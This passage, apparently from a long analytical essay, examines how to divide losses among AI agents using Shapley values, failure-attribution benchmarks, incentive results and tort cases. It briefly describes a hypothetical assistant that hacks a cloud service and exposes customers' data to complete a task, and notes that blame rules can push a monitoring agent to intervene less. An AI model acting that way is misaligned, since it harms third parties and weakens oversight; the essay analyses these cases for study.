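A developer who wants to know where to start debugging may need only one name, and Chen and colleagues designed their benchmark for developers. Both definitions are too crude for dividing a loss. B's vendor would object to bearing the whole loss under TraceElephant's rule, because A's mistake would have cost 20 even if B had checked perfectly. A's vendor could object to Who&When's rule, because B's check was there to catch such mistakes.

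TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems. The best method in Chen and colleagues' tests identified the responsible agent in 66.7 percent of cases and the decisive step in 33.3 percent. It was given the correct answer to the task and could rerun the system to test possible causes of the failure. Without the correct answer, it scored 60.6 and 27.6 percent. Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, a system with a central orchestrator. Attribution methods located the decisive step in 8 percent of cases when it fell in the first third of the run and in 52 percent when it fell in the last third.

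In October 2026, Guo and colleagues compared eight strategies on 1,228 failed runs, divided into five sets, from Who&When and its successor, Who&When Pro. Their own method was best or tied for best at finding the decisive step in every set, and it beat judging the whole log at once by 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points. It examines how agents use one another's information, rather than computing Shapley values, and distinguishes an agent that introduces an error from one that passes it on. In one failed run, a program had correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the farthest-apart birthplaces of American presidents, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. Researchers planted the errors in three of the five sets, so a correct answer there means finding the planted error, which is easier to define than responsibility for a natural failure.

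Ma and colleagues provide the only direct evidence here that Shapley values help to predict human labels. On the algorithm-generated part of Who&When, their full method found the right agent in 48.5 percent of cases and the right step in 36.2 percent. Without the Shapley value, these figures fell to 42.1 and 24.5 percent. On the harder, hand-crafted part, the full method found the right agent in 56.8 percent of cases and the right step in 18.2 percent. GPT-4o, given the whole log, identified the right agent in 54.3 percent of the algorithm-generated cases, more than the full method's 48.5, although Ma and colleagues claim to beat every simpler method on every measure.

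The gain from the Shapley value may also be fragile. Who&When has 184 cases, and Ma and colleagues set aside a tenth of them for testing. If their scores come from those 18 or so cases, a gain of 6.4 percentage points in finding the right agent means getting about one more case right, although they averaged the scores over five runs.

The human labels have limits too, so a method that disagrees with a label may be right. Chen and colleagues' annotators first worked independently, and their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then settled the uncertain cases by discussion. Chen and colleagues also estimate that at least 21 percent of the failures in Who&When can't be attributed reliably from its logs, which record what the agents wrote but not everything they were given to read.

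Even perfect labels of this kind would barely test a division of blame. If the annotators chose A, a method that assigns A 51 percent receives the same score as one that assigns A 100 percent. If a loss requires both agents' faults, the correct Shapley shares are equal, so the method's score depends on how it breaks the tie. A better test would give people a full account of an incident, including what would have happened under each combination of faults, and ask them to divide 100 points of responsibility among the agents. None of these studies ran such a test, so they provide no evidence about whether people would accept the 60–40 split in the purchasing example.

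## Incentives and incomplete evidence

Vendors who know which rule a court or customer will use to divide a loss can design their agents with that rule in mind. An agent might then do its job less well to lower its share of the blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues proved in 2021 that this can work under Shapley shares, and under any rule that satisfies three of the Shapley value's axioms.

### When better performance brings more blame

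They measure a group's performance by $J(\pi)$, the average total reward when the agents follow the joint policy $\pi$ (later rewards count slightly less). If the agents actually followed $\pi^b$ and the best joint policy is $\pi^*$, the shortfall to divide is $\Delta=J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^b)$. The value of a coalition is the improvement its members could have achieved while everyone else behaved as before:

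$$\Delta_S=\max_{\pi_S}J(\pi_S,\pi^b_{-S})-J(\pi^b).$$

This game is defined by repairing faults instead of adding them. The Shapley value is self-dual, so the Shapley shares are the same either way, but the choice affects some of the other rules below.

*Performance monotonicity* requires that an agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy under which the group performs at least as well, with the other agents' policies held fixed. To see how Shapley shares violate it, consider two repair agents, R1 and R2, that look after a failed server. Each can do nothing, restart the server in a limited mode, or restore it fully. If either agent chooses the limited mode, it blocks a full restoration. The company loses 20 if the server stays down, 11 in limited mode and nothing after a full restoration. (The numbers come from an abstract example by Triantafyllou and colleagues, multiplied by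 ten.)

If both agents do nothing, the company loses 20. Either agent could have prevented the whole loss, so they are interchangeable and each gets 10 of the blame. If R1 instead restarts the server in limited mode while R2 does nothing, the company loses 11. R1 could have prevented this loss by restoring the server, but R2 could not have reduced it, because R1's restart blocked R2. R2 is therefore a null player, and R1 gets all 11. R1's restart reduced the company's loss by 9 but raised R1's blame from 10 to 11.

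With two agents, the reason is visible in the formula. R1's Shapley share is

$$\tfrac12\Bigl[\max_{\pi_1}J(\pi_1,\pi_2^b)-J(\pi_1^b,\pi_2^b)\Bigr]+\tfrac12\Bigl[J(\pi^*)-\max_{\pi_2}J(\pi_1^b,\pi_2)\Bigr].$$

The first bracket compares R1's behaviour with the best it could have done alongside the real R2. The second measures how much R1's behaviour would have added to the harm if its partner had responded in the best possible way. If R1 does nothing, the second bracket is zero because that partner would have restored the server, so R1's share is $\tfrac12\cdot20+\tfrac12\cdot0=10$. If R1 does the limited restart, both brackets are 11, and so is its share. A vendor that finds full restoration too expensive would therefore pay less if its agent did nothing. The extra blame for the limited restart could be defended on the ground that it closes off an option for R2, but R2 wasn't going to use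 that option.

A simulation by Triantafyllou and colleagues shows the same effect in a supervisor. Two agents steer one figure across a grid of 64 cells, some of which carry a heavy penalty. The first agent chooses the moves and sometimes misjudges the hazards. The second can replace a move with the best one, for a penalty of 0.05, and decides when to intervene by estimating how often the first agent acts well. The group performs best when this estimate is correct, so a rule with performance monotonicity has to assign the second agent its lowest blame in that case, which the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not do.

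The formula may explain this, because a perfect partner would need no interventions, and so half of the supervisor's share depends on how little it intervenes. A vendor whose monitoring agent is judged by Shapley shares therefore has a reason to make it intervene less than the monitored agents need. The simulation covers one small grid with two simple agents, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

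### The impossibility result

Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry, null player and performance monotonicity together. The example of the repair agents is enough to prove this. When both do nothing, symmetry and efficiency require a share of 10 each. When R1 makes the limited restart, the null player axiom and efficiency require R1's share to rise to 11, which performance monotonicity forbids.

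Giving up symmetry wouldn't help. If R2 made the limited restart and R1 did nothing, R2 would have to bear 11 by the same reasoning. Performance monotonicity then requires each agent to bear at least 11 when both do nothing, so their shares total at least 22, which exceeds the loss of 20. An allocation rule therefore has to give up efficiency, the null player axiom or performance monotonicity.

The proof doesn't use additivity, so the 50-50 split that excludes null players also fails performance monotonicity. Dividing every shortfall equally among all the agents satisfies it, because any improvement reduces the amount assigned to each agent. But this rule assigns part of the loss to agents that had nothing to do with it, which few vendors would accept.

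Triantafyllou and colleagues used a different incentive condition in their 2022 paper on actual causation. Under their attribution methods, an agent can't reduce its responsibility by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change to avoid the outcome, for example by making more mistakes. This condition concerns a particular outcome in a single run, however, and doesn't remove the conflict over average performance.

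### Rules that give up efficiency

Besides the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, Triantafyllou and colleagues examined three rules:

- *Marginal contribution* blames each agent for the improvement it could have achieved alone. This is the but-for test applied to performance.
- *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as possible, provided that no group of agents bears more than that group could have saved by itself.
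- *Average participation*, their own proposal, takes each non-empty group of agents and divides the improvement it could have achieved equally among its members, leaving out null players. It then averages the results over all $2^n-1$ groups.

| Rule | Efficiency | Total never exceeds the shortfall | Symmetry | Null player | Performance monotonicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
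| Banzhaf index | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marginal contribution | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max-efficient rationality | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Average participation | Weaker form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weaker form |

In the purchasing example, marginal contribution assigns 100 to A and 80 to B, as the but-for test did. Max-efficient rationality assigns 100 in total, but any split that gives B at most 80 is equally good, so it needs a tie-breaking rule. Average participation assigns 50 to A and 43.3 to B and leaves 6.7 unassigned.

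The amount of blame left unassigned grows quickly when several agents have to change their behaviour together. The second simulation is the graph test described earlier, in which all four agents wrongly stay on the upper level. The equal shares of a quarter were based on equal weights, but in the published version the agents have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The total weight on the lower level must reach 1, 7, 9 or 10, which takes at least one, two, three or four agents respectively. The table shows the resulting total blame as a percentage of the shortfall.

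| Rule | One must change | Two must change | Three must change | Four must change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Banzhaf index | 50 | 125 | 75 | 50 |
| Marginal contribution | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | 100 | 33 | 13 | 7 |

With a threshold of 7, the Shapley shares are 8, 8, 25 and 58 percent, because every group that can reach the threshold includes the agent with weight 4. With a threshold of 9, the lightest agent is a null player and the other three each get a third of the blame.

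Average participation does better than the two rules that assign nothing, but it still leaves most of the harm unassigned in the cases that led people to the Shapley value. If two agents independently publish the same price list, it assigns each of them 16.7 of the 100. If ten agents each cause the same harm independently, only all ten together could have prevented it, and average participation assigns them about 0.1 percent of the harm in total.

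In return, average participation has only a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies as long as an agent's improvement doesn't change which agents are null players. The repair agents don't meet that condition. When R1 switches to the limited restart, its blame under average participation falls from 10 to 7.3, as it should. But if the limited mode left a loss of 16 instead of 11, R1's blame would rise from 10 to 10.7. I therefore wouldn't use average participation to divide a loss, though it might work as an internal score for agents whose faults rarely overlap.

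### Whether wrongdoers take enough care

Lando and Schweizer reach a more favourable conclusion about the Shapley value. They ask whether parties who expect to pay their Shapley shares will take due care, meaning the level of care that minimises the cost of care plus the harm. They use due care as each party's baseline, so a party that takes it is a null player and pays nothing.

In their example, two firms pollute a river and kill 100 fish worth 1 each. Either firm's pollution alone would kill 70. Each firm can avoid polluting at a cost of 49, and it is best if both do, because the total cost of 98 is less than the 100 lost if both pollute. Under the but-for test, each firm is liable for only 30 when both pollute. If each expects the other to pollute, it prefers paying 30 to spending 49, so both keep polluting. The Shapley value charges each firm $\tfrac12\cdot70+\tfrac12\cdot30=50$, so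 each prefers to spend the 49. In this example, the firms' incentives exactly match the best overall outcome. If avoiding pollution cost more than 50 per firm, letting the fish die would be cheaper overall, and the firms would keep polluting.

The general argument is short. Let $c_i(x_i)$ be party $i$'s cost of care, $h(x)$ the harm, $d_i(x)$ its payment and $x^*$ due care by everyone. In a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, no party does worse than it would by taking due care and paying nothing:

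$$c_i(x_i)+d_i(x)\le c_i(x_i^*).$$

Add these inequalities for all parties. If the payments cover at least the avoidable harm, $h(x)-h(x^*)$, then

$$\sum_i c_i(x_i)+h(x)\le\sum_i c_i(x_i^*)+h(x^*).$$

The right-hand side is the lowest possible total cost, so the equilibrium must achieve it. Shapley shares satisfy the condition because they add up to the avoidable harm. The condition still holds if negative shares are set to zero, since this only increases the payments.

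This doesn't contradict the impossibility result. Lando and Schweizer guarantee efficient final choices, but not that every partial improvement lowers a party's payment. Their baseline also accounts for the cost of care. Suppose a full restoration of the server costs a vendor 15 and a limited restart costs nothing. If R2 does nothing, then under the best-performance baseline R1's vendor pays 10 for doing nothing, 11 for a limited restart and 15 for a restoration, so it does nothing. But the limited restart has the lowest total cost, so it counts as due care. With due care as the baseline, the agents share only the avoidable 9 if both do nothing, or 4.5 each, and R1 pays nothing if it makes the limited restart. The company bears the remaining 11.

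The argument does not specifically support the Shapley value, because any division works if careful parties pay nothing and the others cover the avoidable harm. Lando and Schweizer show that the NESS test also works. The but-for test would work in the purchasing example, where A's vendor would owe 100 and B's 80, but it can fail when faults overlap, as in the river example. Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value to NESS partly for its axioms and partly because it can account for harm that a careless act prevented.

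Their conclusion also requires a court that knows what due care is and can estimate the harm for each coalition. They establish it for parties who act at the same time. It extends to parties who act in sequence only if the first party's conduct doesn't change what counts as due care for the second. In the purchasing example, this condition holds if B must always check, but not if B may reasonably check less when A seems reliable.

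### Agents that weigh their own responsibility

Software agents could also take future blame into account themselves. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib give each agent a utility equal to its expected reward minus $\lambda$ times its Shapley share of responsibility, where $\lambda$ sets how heavily responsibility counts. By their theorem, an algorithm can compute the Nash equilibria of the resulting game using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The theorem covers outcomes defined by whether the system reaches, or avoids, certain states within a fixed number of steps.

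Whether the equilibria are safe depends on $\lambda$ and does not follow from the theorem. Suppose that not braking saves each of the two vehicles on snow time worth 1, and ignore their own losses in a crash. If neither brakes, their shares are 0.64 and 0.24. If only the first fails to brake, its share is 0.48, and if only the second does, its share is 0.08. These numbers determine the equilibrium for each price.

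| $\lambda$ | First vehicle | Second vehicle | Chance of a crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Doesn't brake | Doesn't brake | 100% |
| 5 | Brakes | Doesn't brake | 20% |
| 20 | Brakes | Brakes | 12% |

If the actual harm to other people from a crash is 20, a $\lambda$ of 5 is too low, and the second vehicle drives on even though braking would be worthwhile. The designer therefore has to set $\lambda$ according to the size of the harm, just as a court sets damages to cover the loss.

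The method for finding equilibria can also accept strategies that are not equilibria. It accepts a random strategy if all the actions the agent might choose give it the same utility, which is valid when responsibility changes linearly with the probabilities. The best-policy baseline can break this condition. For example, suppose two robots each go left or right and collide if they choose the same side. If both toss a coin, going left and going right are equally good for each robot, so the method accepts the pair of strategies. But if one robot switches to always going left, its share of responsibility falls from 0.25 to 0, because the other could have avoided the collision. Each robot therefore has a reason to stop tossing a coin, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

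### Blame when the evidence is incomplete

All these incentives depend on estimated shares of blame, and the investigator often doesn't know exactly how the agents behave. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a safeguard called *Blackstone consistency*, under which an investigator who is uncertain about the agents' policies must never assign an agent more blame than it would get if the policies were known. The name refers to the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

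Given a set of plausible policies that includes the true one, the Shapley shares can be estimated in three ways. The simplest uses a single best guess of the policy, which can overstate both the total and the individual shares. The second uses the plausible joint policy with the best performance. This keeps the total from exceeding the true shortfall, but an individual agent can still get too much blame. The third, which is the only Blackstone-consistent method of the three, calculates each agent's share under every plausible policy and assigns it the lowest one.

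The difference is clearest when one of two agents deleted a file worth 100 and no log shows which. The total is 100 either way, so the second method can assign all 100 to the innocent agent. The third method assigns 0 to each agent, since each may be innocent, so the file's owner bears the loss.

Less extreme uncertainty also leaves blame unassigned. Suppose A's order in the purchasing example was wrong and the investigator knows only that B checks at most half of its orders. Depending on how often B checks, the average loss is between 60 and 100, A's share is between 40 and 60, and B's is between 20 and 40. The Blackstone-consistent shares are 40 for A and 20 for B. If B in fact never checks, 40 of the 100 goes unassigned. Half of that would have been assigned to A, so A's vendor benefits even though the investigator was uncertain only about B.

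In both simulations, Triantafyllou and colleagues gave the investigator increasingly inaccurate estimates of the agents' policies. Blame computed from the investigator's best guess was typically too high for some agent, and the excess grew as the estimates got worse. The Blackstone-consistent Shapley shares never overblamed an agent, but their total shrank as the estimates got worse. The Blackstone-consistent versions of marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even at fairly low uncertainty. Average participation stayed closest to its full-knowledge values, partly because it assigns less blame to begin with, which leaves less room for those values to fall.

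The safeguard also takes more computation. For the four-agent graph, the consistent Shapley shares took about 92 seconds to compute, compared with 2 seconds for the ordinary ones. To make the calculation manageable, the researchers found the best and worst cases for each coalition separately, using a wider set of policies that included some the evidence ruled out. This keeps the guarantee but can leave even more blame unassigned.

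American tort law treats some gaps in the evidence in nearly the opposite way. Under the American Law Institute's recommendations, as Lando and Schweizer describe them, the victim must first prove that a party's negligence caused some of the harm. That party must then supply the evidence needed to divide the damages, and if it can't, it is treated as having caused all of them. In the purchasing example, if the victim proved that both vendors were negligent, it could claim the full loss from either one unless they could show how to divide it. The owner of the deleted file might get nothing, because it can't prove that either agent was at fault.

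The choice matters for AI agents because their vendors often control the logs. Under Blackstone consistency, a vendor can lower its share of the blame by keeping poor records, since more policies then remain plausible. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that assigning too little blame can encourage bad behaviour. One remedy would be to give vendors the benefit of the doubt only for gaps they could not have prevented, and to count missing logs against a vendor that should have kept them.

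## Adding knowledge, cost and fault to the causal shares

In the purchasing example, A's share is 60 whether it misread a smudged catalogue or knowingly ordered the wrong goods, because the harm function includes only the losses that the agents' behaviour caused. Two approaches add factors other than causation. Friedenberg and Halpern replace the harm function with a measure of blameworthiness that depends on what the agents believed and what a better outcome would have cost them. Dehez and Ferey keep the harm function but let a court weight the agents by how badly they behaved.

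### What a group could have done, and at what cost

Friedenberg and Halpern start from a definition of blameworthiness for a single agent. For each alternative action, they calculate how much less likely the agent thought the harm would have been, and reduce that number if the alternative was costly. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the largest result.

A group's alternatives are harder to list. The fishermen who emptied their lake could have lobbied for a catch limit, installed sensors, or gone on a boat trip together to build a sense of shared responsibility, and each plan has many possible consequences. Friedenberg and Halpern leave out these details and attach a cost directly to each way in which the group could have changed the probabilities. The degree of blameworthiness of a group $S$ is

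$$g(S)=\max_{E}\ \max(0,\,P_0-P_E)\cdot\frac{K-\max\bigl(c_S(E)-c_S(E_0),\,0\bigr)}{K}.$$

- $E_0$ is the situation as the agents left it, and $E$ is any situation that $S$ could have brought about by coordinating.
- $P_0$ and $P_E$ are the probabilities of the harm in those two situations, according to whoever's beliefs we use.
- $c_S(E)$ is the expected cost to the members of $S$ of bringing $E$ about and of acting as they would in it.
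- $K$ is a number larger than any of the costs, and it determines how heavily they count. If an alternative costs an extra $K/2$, it counts for half. If $K$ is enormous, costs hardly matter.

The Shapley formula then divides $g(N)$ among the agents, using $g$ in place of the harm function. Only an option's feasibility matters, so lobbying for a catch limit still counts if the fishermen could have done it but didn't want to.

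Suppose the fishermen were certain that the fish would die out. A fine for overfishing would have lowered the probability to 0.1, and introducing it would have cost them 20, with $K=100$. The group's degree of blameworthiness is $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. If no two of them spoke the same language, so introducing the fine would have cost 95, the degree would be $0.9\times0.05=0.045$.

This corrects the total more than the individual figures. Friedenberg and Halpern object that the single-agent definition gives every fisherman a degree close to 0, but their own rule does too. If 100 interchangeable fishermen divide a group degree of 0.72, each gets 0.0072, and none could get more than 0.01 because no group's degree can exceed 1. Under their rule, however, the individual degrees add up to the group's degree.

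The shares also depend on who could have organised the others, which may have little to do with who took the fish. Suppose the only way to coordinate was through the fine, which only a council of five fishermen could have imposed, and all five had to agree. Each of the five would get 0.144 and the other 95 would get nothing, although all 100 overfished. These shares are a reasonable measure of who could have prevented the loss, but it would be strange to use them to decide who deserves reproach for it.

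### The cost of changing one vote

The committee of seven described earlier, which rejected a bill that needed four votes, shows how cost affects one member's share. The member whose degree of blameworthiness was 0.073 believed that each of the other six had a 60 percent chance of voting yes. Using social pressure to raise everyone's chance by $5n$ percentage points would have cost $100n$, and changing her own vote would have cost her another 2,000. A member with the same beliefs who could have changed her vote for 500 has a degree of 0.120.

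The group's degree is 0.390 in both cases. The full committee's best plan is for all seven to apply pressure while this member keeps voting no, which raises the bill's chance of passing from 0.544 to 0.998 at a cost of 700. Friedenberg and Halpern don't state the value of $K$, but $K=5{,}000$ reproduces their figures and shows where the difference comes from. The table lists how much the member adds to the group's degree when she joins.

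| Others already in the group | Added if her vote costs 2,000 | Added if her vote costs 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.196 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.115 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Average | 0.073 | 0.120 |

Acting alone, she could have voted yes and applied a little pressure, raising the bill's chance of passing by 0.338. If the total cost is 2,100, 58 percent of that increase counts, or 0.196, and if it is 600, 88 percent counts, or 0.298. With four or more others in the group, pressure alone works better than changing her vote, so the cost of changing her vote no longer matters.

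A similar calculation can change the shares in the purchasing example. Take the outcome "the company pays for a wrong order", which either agent could have prevented. If precautions are free, each agent gets half of the blame. Now suppose that, with $K=100$, a second look at the catalogue would have cost A 50 and a check would have cost B 10. A alone could have achieved 0.5 and B alone 0.9. Together they could have done no better than 0.9, because one precaution is enough. The shares are

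$$\varphi_A=\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.9)=0.25,\qquad \varphi_B=\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.5)=0.65.$$

B now has most of the blame because its precaution was cheaper. This seems to improve on the causal shares, at least if someone can put a price on an AI agent's precautions. That price could include computing time, delay and the vendor's development costs.

### Whose beliefs count

Another member of the committee voted yes. Based on her own beliefs, her degree of blameworthiness is 0.022, because after voting she could only apply pressure like everyone else. Based on the beliefs of the first member who voted no, the other six members are interchangeable and each gets 0.053, including the one who voted yes. The shares add up to the group's total only if they are all based on the same set of beliefs, so somebody has to choose whose beliefs to use.

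Friedenberg and Halpern say that blame can be judged using either the agent's own beliefs or the beliefs that society thinks a reasonable agent should have had. For example, we still blame a drunk driver who thought he was safe to drive, because we don't accept that belief as an excuse.

An AI agent's own beliefs would be a poor basis for dividing blame. Suppose A believed that B catches 99 of 100 wrong orders. Judged by that belief, the two agents could have lowered the probability of a wrong payment by at most 0.01, so there would be almost no blame to divide. A vendor could therefore protect itself by building an agent that trusts every other agent.

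It is also hard to find out what an AI agent believed. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a hypothetical case in which a user, Alice, tells her assistant to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. The cloud service that stores her details is down, so the assistant hacks into it and exposes other customers' data. In its written reasoning, the assistant notes that it would normally ask permission for such a high-impact action, but that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up. In a person, this would be strong evidence of knowledge, but the paper warns that a model's written reasoning is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

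A Singapore court faced a simpler version of the problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a technical fault, two trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and the losing side argued that the other side had known of the mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, found no such knowledge and upheld the trades. The dissenting judge asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. IMDA leaves open whether the majority's test suits AI agents, which can make choices that no programmer considered. Under that test, a company might escape responsibility simply because it did not foresee what its agent would do.

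The dissenting judge's test is close to Friedenberg and Halpern's second option, and it seems the better one for AI agents. It doesn't reward ignorance, and it uses one set of beliefs for all the agents, so the shares add up. But it only partly restores the distinction that causal shares leave out. It can separate an agent that had no way of noticing the smudge in the catalogue from one that should have, but it can't separate carelessness from intent, because a reasonable agent's beliefs are the same in both cases.

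The result also depends on how broadly we describe the harm. A reasonable person would have thought it very unlikely that Alice's assistant would hack a cloud provider, so any reduction in that probability is tiny too. They would have thought it much more likely that someone outside the contract would lose money. The law usually uses the broader description. IMDA explains that negligence law generally requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the way it came about.

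### Judgments to which no group can object

Ferey and Dehez approach fault from the other direction, by first asking what limits causation places on any fair judgment. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez propose two. Every group of wrongdoers should pay at least the harm it would have caused by itself, and at most the harm that its participation added. If $x_i$ is what wrongdoer $i$ pays, then for every group $S$

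$$v(S)\ \le\ \sum_{i\in S}x_i\ \le\ v(N)-v(N\setminus S).$$

The payments must also add up to $v(N)$, which makes the two limits equivalent. If one group pays less than the harm it would have caused alone, the rest must pay more than the harm they added. Game theorists call the set of divisions that meet these conditions the *core*, and Ferey and Dehez call such divisions unobjectionable.

In the purchasing example, the core allows A to pay anything from 20 to 100 and B anything from 0 to 80. The lower limits are the losses each agent would have caused alone, and the upper limits are the but-for amounts. Neither set of amounts worked as a division of the loss by itself. The Shapley shares of 60 and 40 are halfway between each agent's limits.

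Ferey and Dehez focus on *sequential liability games*, in which each wrong adds to the harm caused by the earlier wrongs and could not have done so without them. The purchasing example is one of these, with immediate damages of 20 and 80. If a returns agent R then misses the deadline for sending the goods back, that adds another 30. A coalition's harm is the sum of the damages, taken in order, up to the first missing agent. A and R without B, for example, cause only 20. A court therefore needs only one number per agent, which means three instead of eight here and ten instead of 1,024 for ten agents.

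The Shapley value divides each immediate damage equally among the agent that caused it and all the agents before it:

$$\varphi_A=20+\tfrac{80}{2}+\tfrac{30}{3}=70,\qquad \varphi_B=\tfrac{80}{2}+\tfrac{30}{3}=50,\qquad \varphi_R=\tfrac{30}{3}=10.$$

Besides Young's axioms, Ferey and Dehez offer two conditions that, together with efficiency, give these shares in sequential cases. An agent that causes no immediate damage must pay the same as the next agent in the sequence, and no agent's payment may depend on damage that came before it. If A and B had caused no immediate damage, all three agents would split the 30 equally and R would pay 10. By the second condition, R pays 10 whatever the earlier damages were. If only A's damage were 0, A and B would split the 100 left after R's payment, so B would pay 50. B's payment can't depend on A's damage, so B still pays 50 in the actual case. A pays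 the rest of the 130, which is 70.

They compare the Shapley value with three other rules, which give the following results here.

| Rule | A | B | R | In the core? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal division | 43.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 | No |
| But-for amounts, each reduced by the same sum | 83.3 | 63.3 | −16.7 | No |
| Nucleolus | 67.5 | 47.5 | 15 | Yes |
| Shapley value | 70 | 50 | 10 | Yes |

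Equal division charges R 43.3 for a mistake that added only 30. The second rule would pay R for missing the deadline. Ferey and Dehez describe this rule's results as unobjectionable, but that is wrong whenever the second agent's immediate damage is larger than the third's. The nucleolus makes the strongest complaint of any group as weak as possible. Its results are sensible here, but R's payment can depend on what happened before R acted. If B's immediate damage had been 9 instead of 80, R would pay 13 instead of 15.

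The core is much less useful outside sequential cases. If two agents independently publish the same price list, and either alone would have caused the full loss of 100, the core requires each to pay at least 100, which no division of the loss can satisfy. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge this problem for the two fires and fall back on the Shapley value, which assigns half the loss to each party.

In the salmon pond, the core contains only one division, which charges the whole loss to the firm that poured 50 units. The other two firms pay nothing because neither was necessary. This matches the but-for result, which Ferey and Dehez consider hardly fair in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*. They prefer the Shapley shares of two thirds, one sixth and one sixth, which break the core limits they set for sequential cases. A court can't apply both the Shapley shares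 and those limits here. Since the core is empty in many cases with more than one sufficient cause, its limits seem more natural to give up in such cases.

### Weighting the shares by fault

Where the core allows many divisions, fault can help to choose among them. Recall that we can write any harm function as a sum of parts, each requiring the joint action of a group $T$ and having a size of $c_T$. The ordinary Shapley value divides each part equally within its group. The *weighted Shapley value* divides it in proportion to weights $w_i$ that someone has assigned to the agents:

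$$\varphi_i^{w}(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j\in T}w_j}\,c_T.$$

Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, uses the same parts to characterise weighted Shapley values.

In the purchasing example, the parts are 20 for A alone and 80 for A and B together. Suppose a court finds B's failure to check three times as serious as A's mistake and gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 3. Then

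$$\varphi_A^{w}=20+\tfrac14\cdot 80=40,\qquad \varphi_B^{w}=\tfrac34\cdot 80=60.$$

A's share has fallen from 60 to 40, and B's has risen from 40 to 60. B's share never exceeds 80, however large its weight becomes, and A always bears at least 20, the harm it would have caused alone.

The calculation also works in reverse. Dehez and Ferey showed in 2013 that weighted Shapley values define acceptable judgments and that the weights can be inferred from such judgments. If a court ordered A's and B's vendors to pay 50 each, A would be paying 30 of the shared 80 and B 50. The court would have implicitly treated B's fault as 5/3 times as serious as A's.

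The weights of 1 and 3 come from *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), in which an employee with a leg weakened by polio tripped in the bank's forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital trust. The English Court of Appeal valued the fall at £53,945 and the amputation at £112,008. It assigned the bank all of the first amount and 25% of the second, and the trust the remaining 75%. The bank therefore bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006. Ferey and Dehez identify this division as a weighted Shapley value. With equal weights, the bank would have borne £109,949.

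The court's reasoning matches the two steps in the American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. First, the judge or jury splits the damage by causation into parts that can't be divided further. Then it assigns percentages of responsibility within each part. The Restatement's commentary warns that skipping the first step can make a party pay for harm it didn't cause. If a court skipped it and assigned B 90 percent of the whole purchasing loss, B's vendor would pay 90, although B's fault added only 80. Under the two-step method, the vendor would pay 90 percent of the shared 80, or 72.

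Courts already estimate harms that never happened. In *Dillon v Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electric company's exposed wires and died. The fall alone would have badly injured or killed him, so the company owed damages only for the life and health he could still have expected when he touched the wires. In terms of harm functions, the court subtracted the harm of the fall alone from the harm of the fall and the wires together.

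### When more fault lowers the share

In the sequential cases that Ferey and Dehez study, every part of the harm is positive, so a higher weight always means a larger payment. When either fault alone is enough to cause the harm, one part is negative, and a higher weight can mean a smaller payment, which is the opposite of what a court intends.

Suppose one of the two agents that published the price list, A, did so by accident and the other, B, on purpose, so that their weights are again 1 and 3. Each agent starts with a share of 100. Correcting for double counting then takes 25 off A's share and 75 off B's, in proportion to their weights. A pays 75 and B pays 25, even though B acted deliberately.

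Starting from the actual incident and repairing the faults solves this case. If either fault suffices, only repairing both prevents the loss, so the repair game has a single positive part of 100, which the weights divide into 25 for A and 75 for B. But the same approach makes the purchasing example worse, giving 80 to A and 20 to B instead of 40 and 60. The starting point can change the shares because the weighted Shapley value, unlike the ordinary one, is not self-dual.

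In the salmon pond, if a court triples the weight of one of the firms that poured 30 units, that firm's share falls from 16.7 to 15 percent instead of rising, whether we add the faults or repair them.

A court could instead compute the ordinary Shapley shares, multiply each by the agent's weight and rescale the results so they add up to the total harm. This gives 25 and 75 for the price list, 33.3 and 66.7 for the purchasing loss, and 37.5 percent for the more culpable firm at the pond. An agent's share now always rises with its fault, provided that it and at least one other agent have positive Shapley shares. However, this division violates additivity and can break the causal limits. If B's weight were 10, A would pay only 13 of the purchasing loss, less than the 20 it would have caused without B's help.

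### Where the weights come from

The axioms do not determine the weights. Ferey and Dehez quote Young's remark that symmetry seems harmless but requires a judgement about what we should treat equally. Using the weighted value makes this judgement explicit but no easier. In *Webb*, the court said that the hospital's negligence was "much more responsible for the amputation" and set its share at 75 percent without a calculation. If the court had chosen 65 percent, the hospital trust would have paid about £11,200 less.

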